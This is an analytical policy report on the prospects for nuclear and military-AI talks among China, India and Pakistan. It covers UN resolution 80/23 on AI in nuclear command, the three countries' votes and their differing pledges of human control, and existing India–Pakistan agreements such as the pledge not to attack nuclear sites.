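China faces an American nuclear arsenal about six times the size of its own, while India's arsenal is less than a third the size of China's, so a Chinese planner can reasonably treat India as a secondary concern.

Chinese experts at the SIPRI workshops denied that China affects nuclear relations in South Asia at all, and most opposed three-way nuclear talks. They also thought a nuclear clash between India and Pakistan unlikely, partly because India worries about having to fight China and Pakistan at once. This is hard to reconcile with their denial, since it makes China one of the reasons for India's caution.

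China's government presents itself as a peacemaker in the region. In December 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed the tensions between India and Pakistan among the disputes China had mediated that year, according to The Week's *'No third party involved'* (2025). If China joined nuclear talks as a participant rather than an outside mediator, it would have to answer questions about its own forces.

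Some Chinese specialists, speaking unofficially, have already accepted the connection that Indian experts want China to discuss. Sood took part in the Brookings project on the strategic chain alongside a retired Chinese general, a retired ambassador and a researcher. The Chinese participants acknowledged that China's response to the United States has secondary effects further along the chain. At the SIPRI workshops, one Chinese expert suggested that China, India and Pakistan could formalise their practice of keeping warheads apart from missiles.

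### What China would concede by talking

According to Sethi, China will not discuss nuclear weapons with India because India has not signed the NPT and Beijing does not recognise it as a nuclear-armed state. Chinese experts told SIPRI that three-way talks would require China to acknowledge both India and Pakistan as nuclear-weapon states and to take sides between them.

Joining such a meeting would be a political concession by China, though it could not change India's legal position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China would be treating a country that stayed outside the treaty as an equal in nuclear matters, and other governments might conclude that they could also gain acceptance by staying out and waiting. This would also weaken China's case in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. The group gave India a special exemption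 in 2008, but China openly opposed India's membership in 2016 and argued for a common policy towards all countries outside the NPT. India took this as an attempt to put it on the same level as Pakistan. By joining the talks, China would also be admitting that India has reason to fear Chinese weapons.

Indian officials resent China's appeal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined only in 1992, and Sood calls its stance hypocritical given its help to Pakistan. China's position still has some logic, because it will be hard to keep countries in a treaty that rewards others for staying out. But China could talk to India without recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state. In 1993 the two countries agreed to keep the peace along a border line even though they disagreed about where it ran. They could likewise state in writing that talks would not settle India's nuclear status, and then discuss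 accidents or false alarms.

Security Council resolution 1172 would suit China much better than India as a basis for talks. The resolution, which the Council passed unanimously in June 1998, condemned the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and urged them to join the NPT, under which neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state. It also urged them to resume their dialogue and address the causes of tension between them, "including Kashmir".

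India rejects the resolution. If it accepted the text as a starting point, it would be negotiating how to give up its nuclear weapons while China kept its own. The resolution also pairs India with Pakistan, brings Kashmir into a nuclear discussion, and lets China judge India's tests, although Vajpayee's letter had just named Chinese conduct as a reason for them. In Sood's view, China was able to hide behind the consensus of the Council's five permanent members. Pakistan has not disarmed either, so its diplomats would also find the resolution an uncomfortable basis for talks, even if they like its wording on Kashmir.

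### Pakistan's Strategic Restraint Regime

Pakistan has its own long-standing proposal. It offered India a Strategic Restraint Regime soon after the 1998 tests, and again in the talks on confidence-building measures that began in 2004, according to The Nation's *Strategic restraint in South Asia*. The proposal has three elements:

- restraint in nuclear weapons and missiles
- a balance of conventional forces
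- settlement of disputes, above all Kashmir

Pakistan describes its three proposals as interlocking, meaning that India would have to accept them all together. This makes sense from Pakistan's side, because if it agreed to nuclear limits alone, it would give up part of its protection against a larger army and get nothing in return. But India would have to bargain over Kashmir and the size of its army before it could have a nuclear agreement.

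India has consistently refused a nuclear restraint pact with Pakistan alone. The News, a Pakistani daily, reported after one round of talks that India saw itself as a global player and did not want to be tied to Pakistan on matters such as missile defence or a two-country ban on nuclear tests, preferring to continue work on the existing nuclear agreements. Dawn's *Nuclear restraint potential* concedes that a two-country pact does not fit India's position, since China's military budget was then about three times India's. Any aircraft or missiles India gave up to reassure Pakistan would also be unavailable against China.

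Pakistani supporters of the regime see the absence of outsiders as an advantage. The Strategic Vision Institute, a think tank in Islamabad, argues that the regime would make India and Pakistan less dependent on external powers by keeping the great powers out of their calculations. India sees this as the main flaw because it arms against one of those powers, China.

Pakistan also will not accept India's proposal for a mutual pledge of no first use, which would remove Pakistan's main nuclear answer to a conventional invasion. Carnegie Endowment (2016), a US think tank, argues that both offers failed because each side can easily dismiss a measure that seems to weaken its own deterrent. It adds that people said the same about US-Soviet arms control, yet the two superpowers still reached durable agreements. India's offer is narrower than Pakistan's because it asks for a single promise, though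 a major concession for Pakistan, while the restraint regime would reshape the two countries' relations as a whole.

According to Zeb's *Fragmented Global Nuclear Order*, India and Pakistan held seven rounds of talks on nuclear and strategic confidence-building after 2004, the last in 2012. Zeb, a Pakistani scholar and fierce critic of Narendra Modi's government, writes that India now wants Pakistan to stop cross-border terrorism and dismantle the groups behind it before any meaningful dialogue. Zeb interprets this as a demand that Pakistan accept Indian dominance. An Indian official would say that holding talks after each attack rewards the attackers.

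The disagreement continued in the latest exchanges. On 22 April 2025, the day of the Pahalgam attack, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza spoke at a conference on emerging technologies. Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior military officer, called for reciprocal steps to reduce nuclear risk. Dawn (2025) noted in its report on the speech that India had dismissed Pakistan's earlier proposals and called China "the primary threat".

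In October 2026 Pakistan's UN ambassador called for negotiations on all outstanding disputes, including Kashmir, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). The report does not name the restraint regime, but it covers two of the regime's three elements, restraint in arms and the settlement of disputes.

On 2 November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution from Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to two, with India and Israel opposed, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Bedi said that conventional arms control was a global matter and that security concerns extend beyond individual regions. The vote was not about nuclear weapons or AI, but it shows that India will oppose a regional framework designed by Pakistan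 even when almost no other country does.

### Two against one, and Kashmir

India wants China to accept limits, but it has reason to be wary of talks with only China and Pakistan. China has helped Pakistan's nuclear programme in the past and has become its main supplier of tanks, aircraft and submarines. The two could agree on a proposal beforehand and leave India to refuse it in public. Any agreement would need India's consent, so the harm to India would be mainly diplomatic, and the November vote suggests that it can withstand that. Bashir also insists that China and Pakistan are not military allies, and their interests would not always match. For example, China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which Pakistan refuses to do.

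Kashmir makes a three-way meeting more awkward, because India claims the whole of the former princely state, and Pakistan and China each control part of it. In 1963 Pakistan ceded more than 5,000 square kilometres of it to China in a border agreement that India does not accept.

India insists on settling Kashmir directly with Pakistan, citing the Simla Agreement of 1972. Pakistan wants outside help, and in London Jamil again called for a settlement under the Security Council's resolutions on Kashmir. The two governments' responses to the May 2025 ceasefire reflected this difference. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, President Trump announced the ceasefire first. About half an hour later, India's foreign secretary announced it as an understanding between the two armies and did not mention the United States, while Pakistan's prime minister thanked Trump.

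An unnamed Indian source similarly rejected Wang Yi's claim to have mediated, saying there was "no role for a third party", according to Business Today (2025). An analysis in The Wire warned that if the Indian government stayed silent, it might seem to endorse Wang's account. India does use outsiders in a crisis, as it did with American diplomats in 2019, but it refuses to give them a role in settling Kashmir. A dialogue on AI that left Kashmir off its agenda would not break that rule, though Pakistan might then see less reason to attend.

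### What each state would give away by reassuring the others

Even governments that wanted to talk would have trouble deciding what to tell one another. Suppose India builds an AI surveillance system that searches drone images for mobile missile launchers, and Pakistan fears that India will use it in a counterforce attack. In a three-way meeting, India replies that Pakistan need not worry because the system is for monitoring Chinese missiles in Tibet.

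A bare assurance is worth little, so Pakistan asks for details. India could say that its drones patrol only the Chinese border and pass each stretch of road every six hours. Suppose a Chinese crew needs one hour to drive its launcher between two shelters, and a drone would spot it on the road. If the crew did not know the timetable, the drone would have a one in six chance of catching each move. Over ten moves, the chance of at least one sighting would be

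1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84,

or 84 per cent. If the crew knew the timetable, it could set out just after each drone passed and the chance would fall to zero. India would have spoilt much of its own system to reassure Pakistan.

Saying publicly that the drones were aimed at China might not have reassured Pakistan, because India could move them to its western border and retrain the software on Pakistani launchers. Telling Pakistan privately would not solve the problem either, since India would have to assume that Pakistan might pass the details to China. An official who said the system was aimed at China would also contradict India's public position, since Bedi told the UN in October 2026 that India's capabilities are not directed against any state.

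China would face a similar choice. If India detected a new unit of DF-26 missiles within range of its cities and learned that they had AI guidance, China could answer that the software recognises only American aircraft carriers. To prove it, China would have to show India which features of a ship the software looks for. Beijing would expect India to pass this on to the United States, since the two countries share intelligence, and the US Navy could then disguise those features or put them on decoys. The answer would also leave India wondering about every Chinese missile for which China gave no such assurance.

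Pakistan might want to convince India that an AI air-defence network is not connected to its nuclear forces. India would then ask which radars and communication links do serve those forces. An honest answer would help India avoid them in a conventional war, as Pakistan should want, but it would also give India a list of targets. India might also ask whether Chinese satellites supply data to the network. Saying yes would confirm India's fear of fighting two countries at once and expose a Chinese secret, while India would probably not believe a denial.

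The table lists the details that none of the three would volunteer.

| Information | What an opponent could do with it |
|---|---|
| Where and when sensors look | Move launchers between passes |
| Images and signals that trained the software | Disguise real targets and build better decoys |
| How often the software makes mistakes, and on what | Provoke those mistakes |
| Which networks carry nuclear orders | Attack or break into them |
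| Data and software from a foreign partner | Judge how far that partner would help in a war |

Saalman and Topychkanov describe the same problem where AI is not involved. They warn that an opponent could use further details of deployments and doctrine in military operations, and that openness about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could help an opponent with targeting. Yet a Pakistani expert at their workshops called the lack of information about Indian and Pakistani NC3 an obstacle to confidence-building. Both points are right, but a government can still describe its rules, such as a requirement that a person confirm any warning of attack, without saying where its radars are. The other governments would then have to decide how far to trust an unverified statement.

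### Who gains from restraint, and who from delay

Sethi reports that China is ahead of India and Pakistan in hypersonic and autonomous weapons and in the use of space for surveillance and communications. Higher defence spending explains part of this lead. Sood notes that China and India each spent about $20 billion on defence in 1988, but by 2008 China was spending $133 billion and India $44 billion. The gap has widened since. Budgets pay for the satellites and drones that supply AI with data, though they do not measure skill in AI.

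Pakistan probably has the most to gain from restraint. If all three countries stopped improving software that finds mobile launchers, Pakistan's missiles would stay easier to hide, and it would give up little that it could have built itself. Its diplomacy fits this interest, since it asked the Security Council for guardrails on military AI in November 2026, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Restraint could still be a good idea, but Indian officials will notice that it helps Pakistan, the weaker side.

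If the talks drag on for five years while everyone keeps building, India will probably increase its lead over Pakistan and fall further behind China. It would gain from limits on China but lose from limits that applied only to itself and Pakistan. China loses least from delay because it leads both neighbours, and any limit it accepted for India's sake would also constrain it against the United States. But its lead would not protect it from a crisis that began with someone else's error, especially if Pakistani crews were operating Chinese equipment at the time.

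Chinese supplies make these comparisons less certain. Pakistan can use AI that China sells or lends it as well as its own, so a limit on Pakistani development would leave out part of what India fears, such as the live data on Indian forces that China reportedly supplied in May 2025. A US government commission on China has said that Beijing used the fighting "opportunistically" to showcase its weapons, according to RNA Media's *No Mediation, No Third-Party Intervention*. The commission is a critic of China, and advertising weapons is not the same as directing a war. But if Pakistani officials cannot inspect the software in a Chinese-made radar, someone from China would have to explain its errors to India.

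India also gets data from abroad, and Bashir points to an agreement that gives it real-time access to American geospatial intelligence. If India asked China to disclose what it sends to Pakistan, China could ask India to disclose what it receives from the United States. A Pakistani expert at the SIPRI workshops proposed that outside countries agree not to fuel an arms race in South Asia with their arms sales. If followed, such an agreement would restrict China's sales to Pakistan as much as American sales to India.

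### What the thaw between India and China has changed

Relations between India and China have improved since October 2024, when they agreed on patrols at the last points of friction in Ladakh, the border region where their soldiers had clashed in 2020. Modi and Xi Jinping met in Russia that week, and Modi visited China in August 2025. The strategic dialogue of February 2026 was part of this improvement. Senior Indian and Chinese officials previously had few regular occasions to meet, which was the simplest obstacle to three-way talks and the one that better relations have done most to reduce.

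The thaw between India and China has not changed India's view of Chinese nuclear weapons. In November 2026, two years into the thaw, Kantha described China's nuclear build-up as a growing strain on India's deterrent. He cited new silos, low-yield warheads and a faster launch posture, none of which depends on how patrols behave in Ladakh. China's view of the United States as its main rival does not depend on India.

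The dispute over recognition has not visibly eased either. Sethi described China's position as rigid in November 2024, just as the thaw began, and the published agenda of the February 2026 dialogue did not include nuclear weapons. But Beijing could soften its policy on recognition without changing its arsenal. Saalman and Topychkanov judged that China would object less to two-way nuclear talks with India than to three-way ones, and Sethi urged both governments to use any political reset to start building nuclear confidence. That reset has partly happened, but the two governments have not yet publicly used it for this purpose.

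Pakistan's position on attendance is probably the easiest to change. Pakistan could easily accept China's presence because it does not regard China as a threat. Bashir calls an official three-way process desirable but unrealistic unless India rethinks its strategy towards both neighbours. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who once worked on nuclear policy, has explored confidence-building measures among all three countries in a 2022 paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *WMD in Asia-Pacific* project.

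Relations between India and Pakistan have worsened. The fighting of May 2025 strengthened India's demand for action against militants before any dialogue, and the conflicting accounts of who arranged the ceasefire made outside help a more sensitive subject in Delhi. Modi's government can defend talks with China as a way to keep the border quiet. If there were another attack like the one at Pahalgam, it would find a meeting with Pakistan much harder to defend at home, even one about software errors.

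## What have the three governments said and voted for on military AI?

On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China, India and Pakistan all abstained. This is the closest they have come to a common position on the subject, though nobody has reported that they coordinated.

### Resolution 80/23

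Mexico started consultations on the text in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as sponsors, according to the draft's entry in the United Nations library. None of the six has nuclear weapons. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist.
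- It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that confirm this and that rule out AI starting a decision on nuclear use by itself.
- It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states could develop in disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
- It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its 2026 session.

The resolution does not bind anyone. When Mexico introduced it, its representative pointed out that it cost nothing and created no new process, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). (The First Committee deals with disarmament, and all member states vote there before the Assembly votes.)

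The second paragraph addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that under the NPT covers China but neither India nor Pakistan. At the same meeting, India's representative nevertheless called India a responsible nuclear-weapon state and said this was not "a status for others to grant". The first paragraph's demand for human control applies to every government, but of the three, only China is clearly among those the Assembly asked to publish a policy.

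The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The nine were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of these have nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan, the other three nuclear-armed states, voted neither for nor against the resolution.

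Russia opposed the text because it thought the subject premature and wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss it first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also opposed it, saying that it left out ways AI could improve NC3, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Egypt's representative, who voted in favour, complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they still had not supported it.

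### Why each of them abstained

India explained its abstention on 3 November 2025, after the First Committee had voted on the draft. Its representative began with a commitment that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records India's three reasons for abstaining: AI in NC3 is complex, and states do not yet agree on what the main concepts mean; AI might make NC3 work better; and the Assembly should not stigmatise a whole technology.

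States without nuclear weapons had similar complaints. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text did not deal with what is special about human control of nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India was also right that the text contains little about benefits. The preamble mentions only that AI might help to verify disarmament and reduce risks, not that it might improve warning or make communications safer.

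But India could have voted for the resolution and put its reservations on record, as Switzerland did and as India itself did with a broader resolution on military AI in the same session. India's objections to the drafting were probably sincere, but they do not fully explain why it did not support this resolution. It may not want a majority of non-nuclear states to set standards for its command system.

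According to RSIS, Pakistan had two objections. It said the resolution covered only NC3 and left out other risks involving AI and nuclear weapons. It also said the text ignored how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose about them.

The first objection fits what Pakistan fears from India. Software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers could be part of a conventional surveillance network, outside NC3. India could follow every paragraph of the resolution and still use such software to prepare a counterforce attack. The second objection would protect Pakistan's secrets. If Arceneaux and Feaver are right that Pakistan loosens central control early in a crisis, a full account of its human control would have to include who can launch and when, and Pakistan prefers to keep that vague.

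China's reasons are less clear. RSIS reports only that they resembled those of the other recognised nuclear-weapon states, but Russia and the three Western powers had given different reasons. China's remarks on a separate Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament may help explain them. Its representative objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and said that each country should decide what to disclose based on its own forces and security. China could raise the same objection to a request to publish nuclear policies on AI, although the Assembly asked states to report on their safeguards only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

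China had already accepted part of what the resolution asks for. In November 2024 it agreed with the United States to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble notes this agreement and urges other governments to make similar declarations. India's statement a year later came close to being one. Both countries had therefore publicly supported human control, the central commitment in the text, before they declined to vote for the resolution.

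Public reporting does not make clear how the three governments voted on this item in the 2026 session. India had asked for further deliberation. If it abstained again without proposing its own definitions, that request would look more like a way to postpone the question.

### A broader text that they could support

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. India voted in favour. China and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so they almost certainly voted in favour too. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva for governments to discuss the opportunities and dangers of military AI and what to do next.

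The United States voted against it. The US delegation warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India, Pakistan and China were closer to one another on this question than to the United States or Russia.

In a written explanation of its vote, India said it abstained on two paragraphs because it holds that human rights law creates no obligations in armed conflict, including for the use of AI (India, 2025). In its view, armed conflict is governed by humanitarian law, the body of rules on how to fight, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. India takes the same view of autonomous weapons.

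The broader resolution was easier to support because governments could join the exchanges in Geneva without describing any of their systems. Resolution 80/23 called for more and concerned the weapons that all three governments guard most closely. Their votes suggest that they are willing to discuss military AI in general but become cautious when the discussion turns to nuclear command.

### Autonomous weapons

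An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. All three countries belong to it, and its members decide by consensus.

Pakistan has pressed hardest for a ban. It was among the first states to call for one, in 2013, and it proposed a legally binding instrument to the convention's members in 2023. A treaty would also benefit Pakistan strategically by restraining India, which can spend far more on such weapons. In an October 2025 statement on conventional arms, Pakistan complained that advanced weapons flow unchecked into regions of tension (Pakistan (2025)). But Pakistan is adopting the technology too. Four months after that statement, its air force flew loitering munitions alongside crewed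 aircraft in the Golden Eagle exercise.

India has argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that a new treaty would be premature. It set out its approach in a May 2025 working paper for the convention's members. On this view, a commander who deploys a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, so states should apply the rules they have. Supporters of a treaty reply that it is hard to hold anyone responsible under those rules when software chose the target.

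China supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a working paper of 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gave an unacceptable weapon five characteristics:

- it carries enough of a payload to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
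- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people did not expect

China would accept highly autonomous weapons as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time and they comply with humanitarian law. If a weapon must have all five characteristics before China's ban applies, the ban would cover hardly any real weapon, and an army could accept it with little difficulty and keep its present drones. For example, the ban would not cover a loitering munition that flies to an area, searches for radars and dives on the first one it finds, with no link back to its operator. Nobody can stop this munition, but it attacks only radars and learns nothing on the way. It might not count as acceptable either, since nobody can suspend it, which leaves its status unclear.

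In 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to call on the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained. India and Pakistan neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so they presumably voted in favour. This was a marked change for India, which in December 2023 had been one of four states to vote against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India still had some doubts. India and China both explained their votes in committee, and Pakistan did not, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

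Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* probably reports the vote of autumn 2026, since its total matches neither the 2025 committee count (156) nor the 2025 Assembly count (164). The total shows that support for such resolutions has hardly changed, but not how India, Pakistan and China voted.

The convention's members also met in November 2026. They agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Associated Press reports that they aim to develop regulations by 2028 and that Russian opposition weakened the text. The version published by CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, adds that the United States also resisted and that members left open whether any rules would be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, none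 of the three neighbours can have blocked this outcome. It suits India and China better than Pakistan, which wanted binding law.

Any such rules would directly affect India and Pakistan, which used drones against each other in May 2025. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not settle the nuclear questions. It would cover a drone that attacks an air base, though probably not the software that recommended the base as a target.

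### The summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce voluntary declarations outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in 2026.

Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the "call to action" from The Hague. SIPRI says it did not, while news agencies reported that day that China and the United States were among more than 60 countries to sign. The press reports are probably right, since they named China specifically. SIPRI may have confused the call with a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched at the same summit, which China has never joined.

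China sent a delegation to Seoul in 2024 but did not endorse the "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported. The blueprint went further than the 2023 text and included a commitment to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already adopted that wording as policy. China may have objected to endorsing its rivals' nuclear language, but it has not said so publicly. Two months later, it agreed with the United States on narrower wording.

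China and the United States both declined to join the declaration in A Coruña in 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China did not sign the text, which others had drafted, but the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, presented China's own idea of "human-centered" military AI and called on all countries to be prudent.

India took part in the process but did not endorse the 2023 and 2024 declarations. Pakistan is usually listed as a supporter of both. If that is right, Pakistan accepted broad language on nuclear weapons in Seoul and then abstained on resolution 80/23 a year later. The two positions are compatible because the Seoul blueprint covers many military uses of AI besides NC3, which addresses Pakistan's first objection to the resolution, and does not call on states to publish a nuclear policy.

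### What "human control" covers in each wording

All three governments say they favour human control, but they mean different things by it. The path from a missile warning to a launch has several steps. Sensors collect data, software or analysts interpret it, advisers present options, a leader decides, a network transmits the order and a crew carries it out. A promise of human control can cover all of these steps or only one.

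The table compares the main wordings, including two from outside the region as examples of a broader promise.

| Source of the wording | What it promises or asks for | Systems | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight of NC3 | All nuclear command systems | All, including warning and communications |
| France and the United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Nuclear weapons | Advice, decision and execution |
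| China, with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | The decision |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | Human control of weapon systems that use AI | Weapons in general | Use of the weapon; warning and advice unclear |
| India, November 2025 | Humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | The decision |
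| Pakistan, statements at the UN | Guardrails, so that AI does not speed up decisions beyond human control | Military AI in general | None named |

Suppose India's warning software reports missiles coming from Pakistan, and the prime minister has about six minutes to decide. With no time for anyone to check the report, the prime minister orders retaliation. India has kept its promise, because a human made the decision. But under resolution 80/23, India would also have needed people to oversee the warning system, and acting on an unchecked alarm would be hard to reconcile with that.

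The narrow wording rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which none of the three governments has proposed. China and India have therefore promised not to do something they were unlikely to do anyway. The promise is still worth having, because a future government might be tempted to build such a machine and would then have to break the promise openly. The wording does not cover automation bias or faulty warnings, which are more likely ways for AI to contribute to a nuclear war in the region.

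The weakness of the broader wording is that "oversight" could mean that a team of analysts compares an alarm with independent sensors, or that an officer has 20 seconds to press a button. RSIS lists this among the questions the resolution leaves open, along with how to hold anyone accountable for systems that governments keep secret. India's complaint about undefined concepts is reasonable on this point.

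China's white paper presents the government's position on AI together with outer space and cyberspace. It does not spell out how far the principle of human control extends to nuclear forces. The promise that China made with the United States is clearer about nuclear weapons.

Pakistan's statements are mostly warnings to everyone. In one, it asked whether humans would continue to hold the "off switch" and argued that new military technology without human control could raise nuclear risks and lower the threshold for using force (Pakistan). In its 2025 general statement to the First Committee, it called military AI a "present and urgent challenge" (Pakistan). These warnings cover more of the danger than India's sentence does because they include conventional systems. But they don't commit Pakistan to anything in its own command system, whereas India made a specific commitment.

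### How much the three abstentions have in common

The three governments agree on one substantive point, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China and India have said so in nearly the same terms, and Pakistan's warnings imply it. A joint declaration limited to this point would not require any of them to change policy.

Beyond that, India and Pakistan abstained for different reasons, some of which conflict. India thought the resolution was too negative about AI, while Pakistan thought it covered too few of the dangers. Mexico might have gained Pakistan's vote by adding a paragraph on software that tracks mobile missiles, but India would have seen this as a restriction on its own surveillance. Praising AI for improving early warning and command might have satisfied India, but Pakistan would have found the text even less useful.

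China and Pakistan seem to agree more closely on disclosure, since both argue that states with different forces cannot all disclose the same information. India did not raise this objection to resolution 80/23, but it is no more open than they are about its nuclear command system. All three would probably resist a text that required them to disclose details.

Politics may also explain why the three governments abstained when the other six nuclear-armed states voted against. India and Pakistan belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and Mexico cited the movement's concern about AI in nuclear command when it introduced the resolution. Voting against it would have irritated many of these countries, whose support China also seeks. Abstaining avoided this without endorsing the text, and the resolution was certain to pass anyway.

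*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls resolution 80/23 a cautious step towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India, Pakistan and China could avoid that divide by negotiating among themselves, since no non-nuclear majority would be writing the text, but they would still have to deal with their rivalry. A text that all three could accept would probably have to be narrower than the resolution, and Pakistan would then have the most reason to complain that the text left out the Indian systems it fears.

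## Which agreements already link pairs of the three, and how have they held up?

China, India and Pakistan have no nuclear agreement that all three have signed, but two of the three pairs have spent decades writing rules to avoid unwanted wars. India and Pakistan have two hotlines and agreements on nuclear sites, missile tests and nuclear accidents. India and China have rules for soldiers on their disputed border but none for nuclear weapons. China and Pakistan are partners whose agreements are mostly about helping each other.

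### The pledge not to attack nuclear sites

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes a 1983 meeting in Vienna at which Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist told his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer any such raid by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, the two countries' leaders, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Negotiators took three rounds of talks to put the promise in writing. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to oversee the agreement, but dropped it because India suspected that the contacts would lead to inspections.

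The foreign secretaries of India and Pakistan signed the agreement on 31 December 1988. It bars each country from carrying out, encouraging or joining "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, 1988). These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear material. Each country gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January and whenever something changes. The agreement does not provide for inspections or a complaints procedure.

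India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992. They did so on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after bombing each other's air bases. Officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to the Pakistani foreign ministry's *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) describes it as the 35th consecutive exchange. Each government had expelled the other's military advisers and cut embassy staff in April 2025, but the exchange needs only one diplomat in each capital.

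Analysts disagree about how much this achieves. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment called the exchange so banal that it probably had little practical meaning for peace. Mehmood replies that both armed forces presumably program their weapons not to hit the listed coordinates, and that a commander would need political permission to attack one of the sites. This is plausible, but Mehmood offers no direct evidence. According to several studies cited in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), the lists omit new facilities and probably some nuclear weapons sites. Outsiders cannot check this because the lists are secret. A command centre or an empty missile garrison would not fit the agreement's definition anyway, since neither holds nuclear material.

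The May 2025 fighting may have tested the pledge more directly. Rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani site with a long nuclear history. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani facility. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the fighting, gave a lecture about it in August 2026. According to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, he attributed a strike on Kirana Hills to the unpredictable performance of a particular weapon. This is one critic's account of the lecture, and it contradicts the air force. If it is right, India may still have kept to the letter of the agreement, which prohibits only actions "aimed at" causing damage. The same wording would excuse an autonomous weapon that hit a reactor because its software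 mistook the building for something else.

### The Lahore memorandum and the agreements that followed

In February 1999, nine months after their nuclear tests, India and Pakistan signed a memorandum of understanding in Lahore. They promised to consult on nuclear doctrine, to give notice of ballistic missile tests, to continue their moratoriums on nuclear testing, and to negotiate an agreement on incidents at sea. They also promised to tell each other at once about any "accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident" that could cause fallout or a nuclear war. Experts were to work out the details by the middle of 1999, but by then Indian and Pakistani soldiers were fighting near Kargil, and the work stopped.

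Only parts of the Lahore programme became agreements. The 2005 agreement on missile tests (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*) requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window. The test site and the missile's path must stay at least 40 km from the border and the Line of Control. The missile must come down at least 70 km away, according to the Stimson Center's *Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing Of Ballistic Missiles* (2012), although the figure seems to be 75 km in the ministry's scan of the signed copy.

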